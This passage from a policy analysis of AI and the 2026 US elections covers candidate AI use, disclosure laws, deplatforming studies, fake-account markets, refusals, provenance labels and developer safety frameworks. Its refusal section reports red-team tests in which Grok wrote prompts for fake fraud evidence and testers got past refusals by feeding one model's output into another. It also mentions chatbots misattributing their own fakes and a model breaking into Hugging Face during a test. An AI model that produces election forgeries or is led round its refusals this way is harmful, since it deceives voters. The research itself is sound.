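The trend should be more reliable than the level, because a constant error rate can't produce an increase. Average scores rose significantly from 2024 to 2025 in races for the US House and both chambers of state legislatures. For mayors, the rise came a year earlier. However, 44 states held regular legislative elections in 2024 but only two did in 2025, when the only House races were special elections to fill vacant seats. Part of the rise may therefore reflect different candidates running in different places.

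Hardly anyone disclosed their use of AI. The researchers found a disclosure statement on one campaign website and none in a sample of 505 X posts with flagged images. False positives weaken the result for images, since nobody labels a genuine photograph as AI-generated. Campaign spending reports were not much more informative. In them, 129 candidates reported spending on AI tools, mostly for outreach and logistics, and only four of them had paid for tools that make images, graphics or audio. The detectors found no AI content from 48% of the 129.

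Incumbents' scores were about 20% lower than challengers', the largest difference the study found between types of candidate. The researchers don't establish why. Money doesn't seem to explain it, since better-funded campaigns used slightly more AI. Incumbents may have writers on staff, old material to reuse and more to lose from embarrassment.

In this study, Republicans' scores were only 5% higher than Democrats', although Republicans were responsible for 81% of the AI adverts on Wesleyan's list. Both results can be right, because the two studies cover different years and Gueorguieva and colleagues left out video and outside groups. Democrats apparently use AI for website text about as readily as Republicans do but avoid it in television adverts. Ridout says this is because Democratic voters are more critical of AI and because a party that wants to regulate the technology risks looking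 hypocritical by using it. Talarico even ran an advert titled "Made by humans, not AI".

None of this shows what share of AI use came from the heaviest users. The average challenger's score was about 0.07, which could mean that every challenger used a little AI or that 7% of challengers used it for everything. Many scores were reportedly near zero, so a minority of heavy users probably pull up the average. But these heavy users would be something like small campaigns with AI-written biography pages, which threaten no one. Routine use of AI is broad and mostly harmless.

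### What state laws changed

By the end of 2025, 26 states had passed laws that prohibit deceptive AI content in elections or require its disclosure. Gueorguieva and colleagues ran two tests of whether candidates in those states used less AI, and the results differed.

A direct comparison suggests the opposite. Adjusted for party, funding, incumbency and type of race, candidates' scores were about 6% higher in states with a disclosure law than in states without one. For states with a prohibition, the difference was about 15%. States where campaigns already used a lot of AI may have been quicker to legislate, so this doesn't mean the laws encouraged its use.

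The researchers therefore also compared candidates in the same state before and after its law took effect, while allowing for changes that affected all states in the same year. They detected no difference across all candidates. Federal candidates used modestly less AI under a law (difference −0.035, 95% confidence interval −0.064 to −0.005), but state and municipal candidates did not.

The federal result is weak evidence that the laws work. Almost all federal candidates in these three years ran in November 2024, so a comparison within the same state depends heavily on a few special elections. The researchers also tested several kinds of office separately, which makes it more likely that one result would look significant by chance. They warn against a causal interpretation.

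A simpler reason to expect little effect from the laws is that most cover only "materially deceptive" content, usually in the last one to four months before an election. A candidate who asks a chatbot to write a policy page breaks none of them. The study can't show whether the laws reduced deepfakes of opponents, because it excluded video and did not assess whether anything was deceptive.

### Fakes from abroad

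The same election also had covert fakes. US lawmakers attributed a campaign of celebrity deepfakes to Russia, and chatbots repeated a fake video about Talarico. Attributing the campaign to Russia doesn't identify the operator, which could be an intelligence agency, a contractor or an established network such as Storm-1516. It also doesn't show how many people saw the fakes.

A covert campaign would need an enormous success to compete with $187 million of paid airtime. If a thousand views of a political advert cost $30, the average AI advert on Wesleyan's list would have had about 21 million views. The network of stolen influencers aimed at Canada needed 293 accounts and three months to get about as many plays. This comparison is rough, because the $30 price is a guess and a play on TikTok may last two seconds.

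A covert fake can still matter if it gets into a channel that people trust. A chatbot that repeats an invented story reaches only people who ask a question, but they expect an honest answer and never see the anonymous account where the story began. In this example of the data-void problem, one video and a few chatbot companies matter far more than the number of accounts that shared the video.

Talarico's case also shows how hard it is to separate foreign harm from domestic harm. Texans could see an AI-generated Talarico in Paxton's advert and in the six from Citizens for Sanity. Any of these could have given a voter a false idea of what Talarico believes, and removing every Russian account would have left these domestic adverts in place.

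### Which actors matter most?

How concentrated the misuse is depends on what counts as misuse. If all AI-generated campaign material counts, thousands of candidates are involved and the most active few probably matter little. If only fabricated footage of opponents counts, there are about a hundred known adverts, some of them jokes. The sponsors who can afford to show such footage to millions of people must be fewer still.

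These sponsors are parties, candidates and groups that would have bought attack adverts anyway, not the newcomers that early forecasts predicted. Axios reports that the White House's digital team sets the tone for Republicans with a stream of AI posts praising Trump and mocking his critics. A president's account has a larger audience than any bot network, so a single fake posted there could easily reach more people than a year of covert work.

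Reputation should restrain people who act under their own names, but it didn't stop Paxton's campaign or Blakeman. Paxton's campaign made a video of an opponent saying something they never said, a practice that 95% of likely voters considered unacceptable in a poll Greenwood cites. Blakeman kept posting AI attacks for months, mostly without a disclaimer. Reputation should restrain outside groups least, because they don't appear on the ballot and can change their names after the election.

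## What happens when accounts and operators are removed

DeVerna and colleagues simulated removing accounts without modelling how people would react. After a real ban, followers can find another source, and the person behind the account can return through new accounts, another platform or another AI model. This return is called displacement, and it can undo much of what a ban achieves.

### Twitter's ban of 70,000 accounts

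On 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the US Capitol, Twitter suspended Donald Trump and about 70,000 other accounts. Stefan McCabe and colleagues studied the effects in *Post-January 6th deplatforming reduced the reach of misinformation on Twitter* (2024). Like the supersharer studies, this one used Twitter accounts matched to voter records. It tracked links to misinformation sites across about 550,000 accounts from June 2020 to February 2021.

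*Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) reports that the daily share of posts with such links fell sharply right after the ban. According to a university press release, *Study shows banning false information traffickers online can improve public discourse* (2024), the panel had about 600 supersharers, here meaning the heaviest 0.1% of sharers, and their number fell by more than half. The number of people sharing QAnon material fell from about 650 to about 200 within two weeks, though some of them left by choice.

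People who had followed a banned account and stayed on Twitter also shared fewer misinformation links afterwards. If they mostly retweeted, they may have had less to retweet. The simulation's assumption would then have been roughly right, at least for a few weeks. But these followers had shared more misinformation links than other users before the bans, so they also had more to cut back on if the riot shocked them or they feared being banned themselves.

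The timing suggests that the ban mattered. Misinformation sharing fell as soon as Trump won the 2016 election, but after the 2020 election it stayed high for two months and dropped only in January. However, Congress also confirmed Joe Biden's victory that month, hours after the riot, and people had much less reason to share stories about a stolen election once he took office. McCabe and colleagues therefore could not reliably estimate the size of the ban's effect.

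A second platform can help separate the ban from the news. Buntain and Snegovaya (2025), in *Post-January 6 deplatforming shows long-term effects on ideological polarization among Twitter users*, followed 1,778 Twitter accounts whose owners had answered a political survey, and matched them with Reddit accounts that had behaved similarly before the ban. They scored each account's politics by the news sites it linked to. In simplified form, their model is

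score on day T = a + bT + cX + dXT

where X is 0 before 8 January and 1 from then on. The coefficient c measures a sudden jump and d a change in the trend.

On Twitter, political extremity jumped by about the distance between the Washington Post and the more left-wing HuffPost, then gradually fell over the following year. On Reddit, it fell immediately and the trend didn't change. Reddit users saw the same news, so the news alone is unlikely to explain what happened on Twitter, although Reddit users might have reacted differently to the riot even if Twitter had banned nobody. Conservatives in the Twitter sample were also less likely to remain active.

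### The neighbouring accounts

The study by McCabe and colleagues ends less than two months after the ban. Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) covered nearly three years in *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* and reached a much gloomier conclusion. They sorted the accounts behind more than 400 million tweets about COVID-19 vaccines into 25 communities by who retweeted whom, then compared each community's activity with a forecast based on its earlier behaviour.

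The ban reduced activity in the community that contained Trump's account. The odds that a vaccine tweet came from that community dropped to 0.14 times the forecast, and were still only 0.36 times the forecast from March 2021 to November 2022. But over that longer period, the odds for two neighbouring communities, right-wing influencers and right-wing commentators, rose to 3.6 and 2.7 times the forecast. Their tweets also got more retweets per follower, and the sites they linked to became less reliable. Broniatowski and colleagues conclude that removing accounts appears to have been counterproductive, but do not claim that it caused the increases.

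The odds may exaggerate the growth, because they measure each community's share of vaccine tweets rather than the number it posted. Suppose influencers post 100 of the 1,000 vaccine tweets in a day. A year later, most people have been vaccinated and lost interest, so the total has fallen to 400, but the influencers still post 100. Their share has risen from 10% to 25%, and their odds have tripled from 1/9 to 1/3. A comparison with left-wing communities doesn't solve this if left-wing users were the ones who lost interest. The rise in retweets per follower is harder to dismiss, although arguments over compulsory vaccination could have caused it.

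Both studies could be right. The ban may have reduced misinformation for some weeks before other accounts gradually took over the audience. Platforms can also reverse a removal, as Twitter did when it reinstated Trump in November 2022.

### The Disinformation Dozen

Two months after the Twitter ban, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, argued that removing far fewer accounts would do a lot of good. Its report attributed up to 73% of anti-vaccine content on Facebook to twelve people, the "Disinformation Dozen". Facebook's head of content policy replied that the twelve accounted for about 0.05% of views of vaccine content (Bickert (2021), in *How We’re Taking Action Against Vaccine Misinformation Superspreaders*).

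The two figures are a factor of more than a thousand apart, but they measure different things. According to Bickert, the 73% came from 483 items posted in just 30 groups, and the campaigners did not explain how they chose the groups. An article in Nieman Lab made the same objection, asking how many anti-vaccine groups Facebook had and how many users saw their content. Facebook's 0.05% has the opposite problem, since its denominator includes every news report and health agency post about vaccines. If v is the fraction of those views that went to anti-vaccine content, the share of anti-vaccine views that went to the twelve was at most

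0.0005 / v

If 1% of the views were of anti-vaccine content, the twelve accounted for at most 5% of those anti-vaccine views. If the share was 0.1%, they could have accounted for half, and at 0.07%, nearly three quarters. Facebook didn't publish this share, so its reply shows that the campaigners' sample was weak but doesn't show that their conclusion was wrong. Bickert also didn't say whether the 0.05% covered the months before Facebook began removing the twelve's accounts.

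Facebook's internal research did find extreme concentration, though not necessarily among the same people. The DC Office of the Attorney General (2024) obtained the studies after a long court fight. In one segment of US users, 111 accounts produced half of the vaccine-hesitant content that people viewed. These accounts were 0.016% of all authors, which implies a total of about 700,000. Much of the content broke no rule, because the category included religious objections and worries about how new the vaccines were.

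By August 2021, Facebook had removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to the twelve. No published study isolates the effect of these removals on Facebook. Broniatowski and colleagues found that half of the twelve belonged to a Twitter community of prominent American sceptics, whose share of vaccine tweets fell under the platform's new rules. But the community's tweets soon got 40% more retweets per follower than forecast, and the odds for communities of sceptical doctors and Canadian sceptics rose about fivefold.

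### Moving to another platform

Banned people can also take their followers elsewhere. In *Does Deplatforming Work?*, Klinenberg (2022) measured this for 79 far-right video creators who used both YouTube and BitChute, a smaller site with looser rules. After a YouTube ban, their BitChute views rose by 50% and their weekly income in Bitcoin by 30%. The extra views replaced only 5.9% of those lost on YouTube, but the extra income replaced about 65% of the lost revenue.

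The few fans who donate are likely also the ones who will follow a creator to another site, so a banned creator keeps enough income to carry on. A ban therefore works well if the harm comes from casual viewers coming across the videos, but badly if it comes from a small, committed group.

Bans also seem to reduce public interest in the people banned. Tech Policy Press' *Deplatforming Reduces Overall Attention to Online Figures* describes a study of 101 influencers in which attention a year after a ban was down by 64% on Google and 43% on Wikipedia. These influencers had built an audience under a name, and a new account can't fully restore that audience. Covert operators mostly don't rely on a known name, so bans may not affect them in the same way.

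### Doppelganger

Doppelganger is a Russian campaign that copies the websites of real news outlets and fills the copies with propaganda. The digital rights group Qurium and EU DisinfoLab exposed it in September 2022. Qurium's *Exposing The Evil Empire of Doppelganger Disinformation* (2024) reports that the campaign and its servers were still running almost two years later, and that some of the servers were in large European data centres.

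On 4 September 2024 the Justice Department (2024) announced that it was seizing 32 of the campaign's web addresses under money-laundering and trademark law. DFRLab found 12 replacements registered within a day, some of them seconds apart, with the same names as seized sites but different endings, such as .cc or .pw (*Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures*, 2024). There may have been more that DFRLab didn't find.

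The 12 replacement addresses probably cost a few hundred dollars at most, since a web address usually costs between a few dollars and a few tens of dollars a year. The seizure also broke every existing link to the 32 sites, but Doppelganger was used to posting new links. A study quoted in the blog post *Beware of evil twin misinformation websites* found that 9,184 Twitter accounts had made 10,066 of the campaign's posts, barely more than one each. Twitter banned many of the accounts soon after they started posting, and the campaign kept replacing them. An operator that expects to lose an account after one post has already budgeted for replacing it.

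Sanctions had not stopped the campaign either. The United States sanctioned the Social Design Agency, one of the contractors behind Doppelganger, in March 2024, but still had to seize the campaign's web addresses six months later. Sanctions freeze an operator's assets in the sanctioning country and forbid people there to do business with it. A Moscow contractor working for the Russian government may have few foreign assets to freeze. Sanctions should hurt more when an operator depends on Western banks, hosting companies or customers.

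These measures may still have taken up the operators' staff time and lost them some of their audience, but nobody outside the operation has measured either effect. The seizure also made an FBI affidavit public, which gave researchers and platforms evidence they could use against the rest of the network.

### What a new account costs

The effect of banning an account depends largely on the price of replacing it. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes one of the regular tests of the market for fake engagement by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence. In autumn 2025, the researchers bought likes, comments, shares, views and followers from ten sellers for non-political posts on seven platforms. They identified 30,011 fake accounts that delivered the order, then checked what the platforms removed.

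| Platform | Price of a fake account (euro cents) | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement still online after four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 0.8 | 22% | 84% |
| X | 1.3 | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 6.7 | 55% | 56% |
| TikTok | 7.2 | 4% | 68% or 83% (the study gives both) |
| Facebook | 8.6 | 39% | 79% |
| Bluesky | 11.6 | 55% | 100% |
| VKontakte (Russian) | 71.5 | 96% | 70% |

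The platforms removed an average of 50.4% of the fake accounts, up from 13% in 2024. But much of the engagement remained after the accounts were gone, so a customer who paid to make a post look popular for a week still got that result. VKontakte, for example, deleted nearly all the accounts but left 70% of their activity in place.

Removal also did little to raise the price of accounts on X. The platform deleted 82% of them, but they were still almost the cheapest to buy. Accounts on VKontakte cost 55 times as much, probably because people can register only through its phone app, which is harder to automate. But a standard package of likes, comments, views and followers cost more on X than anywhere else, perhaps because sellers have to replace what the platform deletes.

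If a platform banned all 1,000 of an operation's accounts every day, replacing them for a year would cost about €4,700 on X and €261,000 on VKontakte. A user linked to Rybar priced a year of work at up to $600,000, and a budget of that size would easily cover the replacements on X. At the X price, all 9,184 Doppelganger accounts would have cost about €120. These prices are for accounts with no history and few followers, so they don't apply to one like the Fish Food account with 600,000 followers.

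The price of an account includes the cost of passing phone verification. Most platforms text a code to a new user's phone, so sellers rent out numbers that can receive one. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks these prices at more than 500 services. Using its data, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues report that the cheapest verification costs a few euro cents. Between 2024 and 2025, verification became more expensive for YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, stayed the same price for TikTok, and became cheaper for X and VKontakte. VKontakte accounts became far more expensive over the same period, so phone numbers can't be what makes them scarce.

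Fake accounts can also buy adverts, which largely removes the need for followers. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues spent €130 on adverts launched from purchased accounts and got 206,234 views, or about 1,600 per euro. The platforms' own advertising systems delivered these views, so many of the viewers were probably real people. The team spent another €121 on 17,442 fake comments on the same adverts, at 0.7 cents each. Instagram adverts received more than three times as many fake comments as the team had ordered, while none got through on TikTok.

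Sellers may be a better target than their accounts, since there are far fewer sellers. One seller, apparently based in Russia, received about $265,000 in 681 cryptocurrency payments over 26 months through an account at the exchange Binance. EU sanctions forbid companies from providing such accounts to Russian residents, so existing law might allow the account to be closed if the seller really is Russian and an EU branch of Binance holds it. But the researchers could fully trace only four of their own ten payments, and a seller can open a new wallet in minutes.

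### When an AI company bans an operator

An operator banned from ChatGPT can open another account, switch to a rival or run an open-weight model. Each of these has happened. OpenAI banned Stop News twice, the campaign against Takaichi went ahead after ChatGPT refused to plan it, and CopyCop moved to modified versions of Llama 3.

Nobody knows what share of banned operators come back, because a company can count only those it recognises. An operator that has moved to its own servers looks the same from the outside as one that has given up, so a ban can appear to have worked when the operator is still active.

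An operator whose AI account is banned can switch to an open-weight model, which is adequate for short posts. If a rented server costs $2 an hour and produces 20,000 comments in that time, each comment costs a hundredth of a cent. Getting a comment posted cost 0.7 euro cents in the NATO experiment, about seventy times as much. The ban therefore raises only the cost of writing comments, which is a small share of the operator's total cost.

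Switching to an open-weight model is also easy. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues built a system that took instructions from a spreadsheet, had GPT-4o write the posts, generated images and video with another company's tools, and published everything without human help. Replacing GPT-4o with an open-weight model would mean changing one step. The operator would need someone who can run a server, and could lose quality in less common languages or in long articles like those of Bogus Bylines. That might be a real obstacle for a small contractor, but it would not be for an intelligence agency.

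A ban does more damage to an operator when the company shares what it learned, as Meta did in the No Bell case. If the platforms where the operator posts act at the same time, the operator loses its audience as well as the AI tool it uses to write.

### Who can still act

Companies can close accounts, but only governments can seize web addresses, impose sanctions or use intelligence on who runs an operation. The US government cut much of this capacity in 2025. According to The National Interest (2026), it closed the FBI's task force on foreign influence and the State Department's Global Engagement Center, even as a new national security strategy treated foreign influence as a threat to sovereignty. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* reports that the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, reduced the Foreign Malign Influence Center, the last federal body dedicated to tracking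 such operations, and moved its work to other parts of the intelligence community.

Some of the work continued. Gabbard chose two officials, who both already held other posts, to share the job of coordinating intelligence on threats to the 2026 elections, according to The Record's *ODNI taps officials to coordinate response to foreign election threats*. By July, the Brennan Center's *To Protect Elections, Congress Must Rein in Intelligence Agency* (2026) was accusing Gabbard's former office of neglecting foreign threats to pursue debunked claims about past elections. The Brennan Center often criticizes the administration, but other accounts also describe a decline. States and companies reported getting less federal help, according to DiMolfetta's *Trump admin's retreat from foreign-influence fight is weakening US defenses, sources say* (2026).

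The change was most visible at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their elections. In 2024 it ran a war room to exchange information with state and local officials, briefed reporters every few hours and warned the public about foreign disinformation. Political Wire's *CISA Retreats From Election Security Ahead of Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report from the eve of the 2026 vote, which expected the agency to be largely absent. A county official who found a fake video about a polling station on election morning would have had fewer people to call.

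Trust had weakened too. Lyngaas and Perez, in *States’ mistrust of Trump’s fraud crusade could hinder fight against foreign influence*, report that some federal officials feared state officials would be suspicious of even routine messages from the FBI. Rebuilding a unit would not quickly restore that trust. None of these reports measures how many operations went unnoticed as a result, and there may never be a good count because fewer people are looking.

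The Brennan Center asked AI companies and platforms to fill the gap by looking harder for foreign operations and publishing what they found. But platforms have a poor record of acting on outsiders' reports. When Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts still online, no platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5%. TikTok removed the fake activity from the posts the researchers reported but left similar activity on other posts.

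## Choosing defences by who does the harm

A ban barely slows an operator that can replace an account for a cent, but a well-known influencer who is banned can lose much of their audience. The most determined actors are the most likely to evade rules that apply to everyone. Whether bans or general rules are the better choice therefore depends partly on how much of the harm comes from a few actors.

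### A small model

This model is only illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose a small top group of actors causes a share s of all the harm. An actor-level defence, such as a ban, targets identified accounts or operators. It catches a fraction d of the top group's harm, and a fraction r of that comes back through displacement. The share of all harm that it removes is

s × d × (1 − r)

A general defence, such as a refusal rule in an image generator, applies to every user. It cuts the harm done by the people it affects by a fraction u, but a fraction e of the top group gets round it. If those who get round it are as harmful as the rest of the group, it removes

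u × (1 − s × e)

If d, r and u are all 0.5 and e is 0.9, the actor-level defence removes more harm than the general one only when s, the top group's share of the harm, is above about 0.71. If the top group causes 80% of the harm, the actor-level defence removes 20% of the total and the general defence removes 14%. If the top group causes 30%, the actor-level defence removes 7.5% and the general defence removes 36.5%.

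Several studies have found top shares of around 80% for posts and links. Nobody has measured the equivalent share for harm, so it is hard to say whether it is above or below 0.71.

The threshold also moves a lot with displacement. The general defence removes 0.14 in every row of this table, since displacement doesn't affect it.

| Share displaced (r) | Removed by actor-level defence when s = 0.8 | Actor-level defence wins when s is above |
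|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 | never |

The case for bans depends as much on general defences being easy to evade as on a few actors doing most of the harm. If only half the top group could evade the general defence, that defence would remove 30% of the harm when s is 0.8, and the actor-level defence could not beat it at any level of concentration.

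A defender can also choose how large a group to target. A larger group causes more of the harm, but moderators will catch a smaller share of it. The ten accounts that DeVerna and colleagues identified were behind about a third of the retweets of untrustworthy sites, and a platform could ban all ten in an afternoon. If half of those retweets came back, the ban would still cut the total by about 17%. In the data of Chen and colleagues, about 38,000 accounts shared 80% of the AI images. If moderators caught a tenth of what those accounts shared and half of what they caught came back, the total would fall by only 4%.

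A defender can use both defences. If they work independently, together they remove 33% of the harm when s is 0.8. This is almost the sum of their separate effects, because the defences mostly affect different people. The choice between them matters when money or political support is short. The model leaves out the burden each defence places on innocent people.

### Bans, customer checks and money

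In the model, r is much higher for covert operators than for people whose audience follows them by name. Companies can lower r for covert operators by acting together, but someone must first identify them.

AI companies could also check the identity of their heaviest users, as banks do with large depositors. A company could, for example, ask for identification from anyone who generates more than 1,000 political posts or articles a month. DC Weekly, which published almost 3,000 articles a month in 2023, would have exceeded that threshold once it began rewriting them with AI. The seven invented Iranian journalists would not have, because together they placed fewer than seven articles a month.

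An operator could stay below the limit by splitting its work between ten customer accounts, unless the company noticed that the same card paid for all of them. The operator could also run an open-weight model, as CopyCop does. These checks would probably work better against commercial video farms, because generating thousands of videos takes far more computing power than generating text, and a small business may not want to run its own servers. They would also inconvenience many lawful heavy users, such as newspapers that translate their articles.

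Platforms are well placed to limit paid reach because they sell it. A platform that verified every advertiser could have stopped the NATO researchers from running adverts through purchased accounts, without judging whether any advert was true. An operator who couldn't buy adverts would have to build an audience or buy fake engagement, which often doesn't reach real people.

Cutting off income is a good defence against people who post political fakes for money, such as the teams behind some of the disinformation in Britain. It does little against an operator on a government salary. It is also less effective when only one platform does it. Creators banned from YouTube, for example, moved to BitChute.

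US law bars broadcasters from censoring a candidate's television adverts but lets them reject adverts from outside groups. A station could therefore refuse a deepfake of Talarico from Citizens for Sanity but would have to run one from Ken Paxton's campaign.

### How well refusals work

*LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the Brennan Center's tests of popular chatbots and media generators, which ran between February and August 2026, with the image tests repeated in October. The researchers first posed as believers in election conspiracy theories, drawing on the profiles and feeds of real election deniers. All six chatbots rejected the false claims, even when the researchers pressed them.

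Even so, half the answers contained an inaccuracy or a bad citation, according to *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026), an interview with Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the study. Claude, for example, correctly explained why bribing one election worker wouldn't rig an election, but added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present, which no state requires. Many of the broken links led to federal web pages that the Trump administration had taken down.

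These results are reassuring about voters who ask a chatbot whether voting machines are rigged, but they are less relevant to propagandists, who don't need the chatbot to agree with them.

The media tests were closer to what a propagandist would do, and the results were much worse. The researchers asked chatbots to write 100 prompts for fake evidence of election fraud. Most refused, but xAI's chatbot Grok wrote them. In one run, its response included a note that election disinformation wasn't on its list of disallowed activities. Every image, video and audio tool then produced some convincing fakes, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a federal memo about millions of ineligible voters.

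The researchers easily got around some refusals by giving one model's output to another. The slower version of ChatGPT would not make a fake Homeland Security memo, but it offered one marked as fictional, from a "Department of Hypothetical Security". The faster version then removed the marking and restored the department's real name. A tool from the video company Runway drew a scene of someone tampering with mail but replaced the ballots with ordinary letters, which Google's Gemini changed back to ballots.

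By October, OpenAI had closed the gap between the two versions, and ChatGPT consistently answered these prompts with cartoons. In *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images*, Ahmed and Doyle (2026) retested six generators and found real safety improvements at only one company. Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though some of the text was garbled. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images. The paper's title slightly overstates these findings, since dropping a watermark makes a fake more convincing but doesn't make the model more willing to produce it.

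Two years earlier, the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* found that image tools produced election disinformation in 41% of tests. Both groups' results show that someone who keeps trying can get a fake, but the groups used different prompts and tools, so we can't tell from their results whether refusals have become rarer.

Refusals do so little against organised operators mainly because those operators keep trying. Suppose that each of six image generators refuses half of all such requests, at random. Someone who asks one generator once fails half the time, but someone who tries all six fails less than 2% of the time. The same refusal rate therefore gives a u of 0.5 for casual users and an e of about 0.98 for determined ones. Even if every generator refused 90% of the requests, a person who tried all six would succeed 47% of the time.

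Casual users do send a lot of requests, though. OpenAI said ChatGPT refused over 250,000 requests for images of the presidential and vice-presidential candidates in the month before the 2024 election. Many of the senders probably wanted a joke rather than a forgery.

Cartoons are a sensible compromise for those people. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) explains that when a request involves election interference or discouraging voters, the company draws the image as a cartoon so that nobody mistakes it for evidence. This takes very little away from a satirist, though a forger could presumably ask another company's tool to turn the cartoon into a photograph, just as Gemini put the ballots back.

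### Labels and disclosure

A provenance label records where a picture came from. OpenAI attaches two kinds to its images. C2PA metadata carries details of the image's origin but can disappear when someone takes a screenshot. SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google, is harder to lose. OpenAI also offers a public tool that checks for its own labels. Bernard (2026) points out in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that, according to the tool's own guidance, a determined person can strip them.

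Labels on AI-generated images help only if something reads them. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires companies to label the images they generate and offer free detection tools, but Norden notes that one company's tool doesn't have to read another's labels. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* that most chatbots weren't looking for the labels. In earlier tests, several had said their own fakes were genuine and even credited them to real photographers. Gemini was the exception after the law took effect, reading the metadata and telling users that it was only one piece of evidence.

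Social media users see a label only if the platform reads it and shows it, and TikTok had labelled only 1.4% of the AI posts that AI Forensics found. If law-abiding companies label almost all their AI output, voters may also come to expect a label on AI images, and an unlabelled fake from an open-weight model may then look more genuine.

Disclosure laws put the duty on whoever publishes the material. A party committee with a name, an office and lawyers will usually comply, but a covert operator abroad will ignore the law. Even when the publisher complies, voters may not notice the disclosure. The American Prospect's *American Politics Inundated With AI Deepfakes* (2026) describes a National Republican Senatorial Committee video in which an AI version of James Talarico reads Talarico's old social media posts. The words "AI Generated" appear in tiny letters in the bottom right corner. Across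 all candidates, state laws had no detectable effect on AI use, though most of them cover only deceptive content.

A minimum size for the notice would fix the tiny lettering, but it wouldn't stop an advert from making a false claim while labelling its pictures correctly.

### What OpenAI did with persuasion

AI companies have to decide whether to treat persuasion as a dangerous ability in the model or as a kind of misuse by particular customers. OpenAI has changed its mind about this. Its Preparedness Framework lists the abilities it tests for before releasing a model, and the first version, from December 2023, included persuasion alongside hacking, weapons such as biological and nuclear ones, and the model's ability to act by itself.

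OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it in April of that year. A tracked risk now has to meet five criteria:

1. There is a plausible path from the ability to severe harm.
2. Tests can measure the ability.
3. The harm would be severe, which means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
4. The harm would be new, in that nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021.
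5. The harm would be immediate or impossible to put right.

OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't fit these criteria and that many of its risks need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It would rely instead on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and on investigations of misuse. Under the third criterion, severity, a stolen election counts only if it leads to mass casualties or enormous economic losses, so most political harm is excluded, however persuasive the model is.

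Critics soon objected. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving persuasion from a core risk to a matter for regulation or its usage rules. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, complained that persuasion wasn't even among the "research categories", the risks OpenAI doesn't yet track but wants to study. OpenAI can't release a model that reaches the "high" threshold for a tracked risk until it has adequate safeguards. Because persuasion is no longer tracked, a sudden jump in persuasiveness doesn't trigger that rule.

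OpenAI's choice makes sense if distribution is the main obstacle for propagandists. A limit on the model's persuasiveness would have done little about Dark Clark, which mostly used ChatGPT to write reports. The choice makes less sense when a chatbot steers its own users, as in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. In that case the developer is the top actor, and its investigators can't be relied on to police their own employer. OpenAI's guidelines forbid manipulating users, but outsiders would have to test whether the models comply.

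The usage rules have also loosened. In 2026, OpenAI banned only "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, and allowed campaigns to use its tools for planning, translation and everyday writing. Bernard noticed in June that this didn't match the company's formal policy, which still banned any use for political campaigning. The newer rule is easier to defend, since a volunteer who translates a leaflet harms nobody, but OpenAI doesn't say how many messages count as scaled.

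OpenAI is now rewriting the framework again, though its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, still assessed the upcoming Astra model under the existing version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, attributes the rewrite to two events in the summer. Astra might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and an unreleased model had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Both events concern hacking, and neither suggests that persuasion will return to the framework.

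### Google DeepMind, the EU and other developers

Google DeepMind went the other way in September 2025, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets thresholds for dangerous abilities. A model reaches the new threshold if someone could use it to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. This puts persuasion back among the abilities a company checks before release, when it can still protect every user at once.

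Severe harm is hard to test for. An experiment like the one by Hackenburg and colleagues can measure how much a conversation changes someone's views, but the harm also depends on how many people have the conversation and what they do next. A threshold for manipulation also wouldn't cover a forged photograph of a ballot box, which needs no conversation. In the Brennan Center's tests, the image tools of the company with the most explicit threshold put the ballots back and later dropped their visible watermark. Bernard found that Google's election page didn't discuss safeguards against making deceptive content with Gemini or its other media tools.

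The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also treats manipulation as a risk of the model. Developers can choose to follow the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter requires signatories with the most powerful models to assess four risks and keep them at an acceptable level: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation covers attempts to distort beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers.

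OpenAI signed the code, so it must assess for the EU a risk that it removed from its own framework three months before the code came out. Google and Anthropic also signed, while xAI signed only the safety chapter, the one that covers manipulation. Meta refused to sign but is still subject to the Act. The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. One weakness of the code is that signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, so two companies could test equally persuasive models and reach opposite conclusions.

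Other developers' election safeguards vary widely. According to Bernard, Anthropic bans election misinformation, looks for it with automated classifiers and investigators, and tests whether its models will run an influence campaign on their own. xAI had no clear election policy. Meta's election statement didn't mention safeguards for its own AI models. The licence for Llama, Meta's open-weight model, forbids disinformation, but CopyCop evidently used Llama to produce it anyway.

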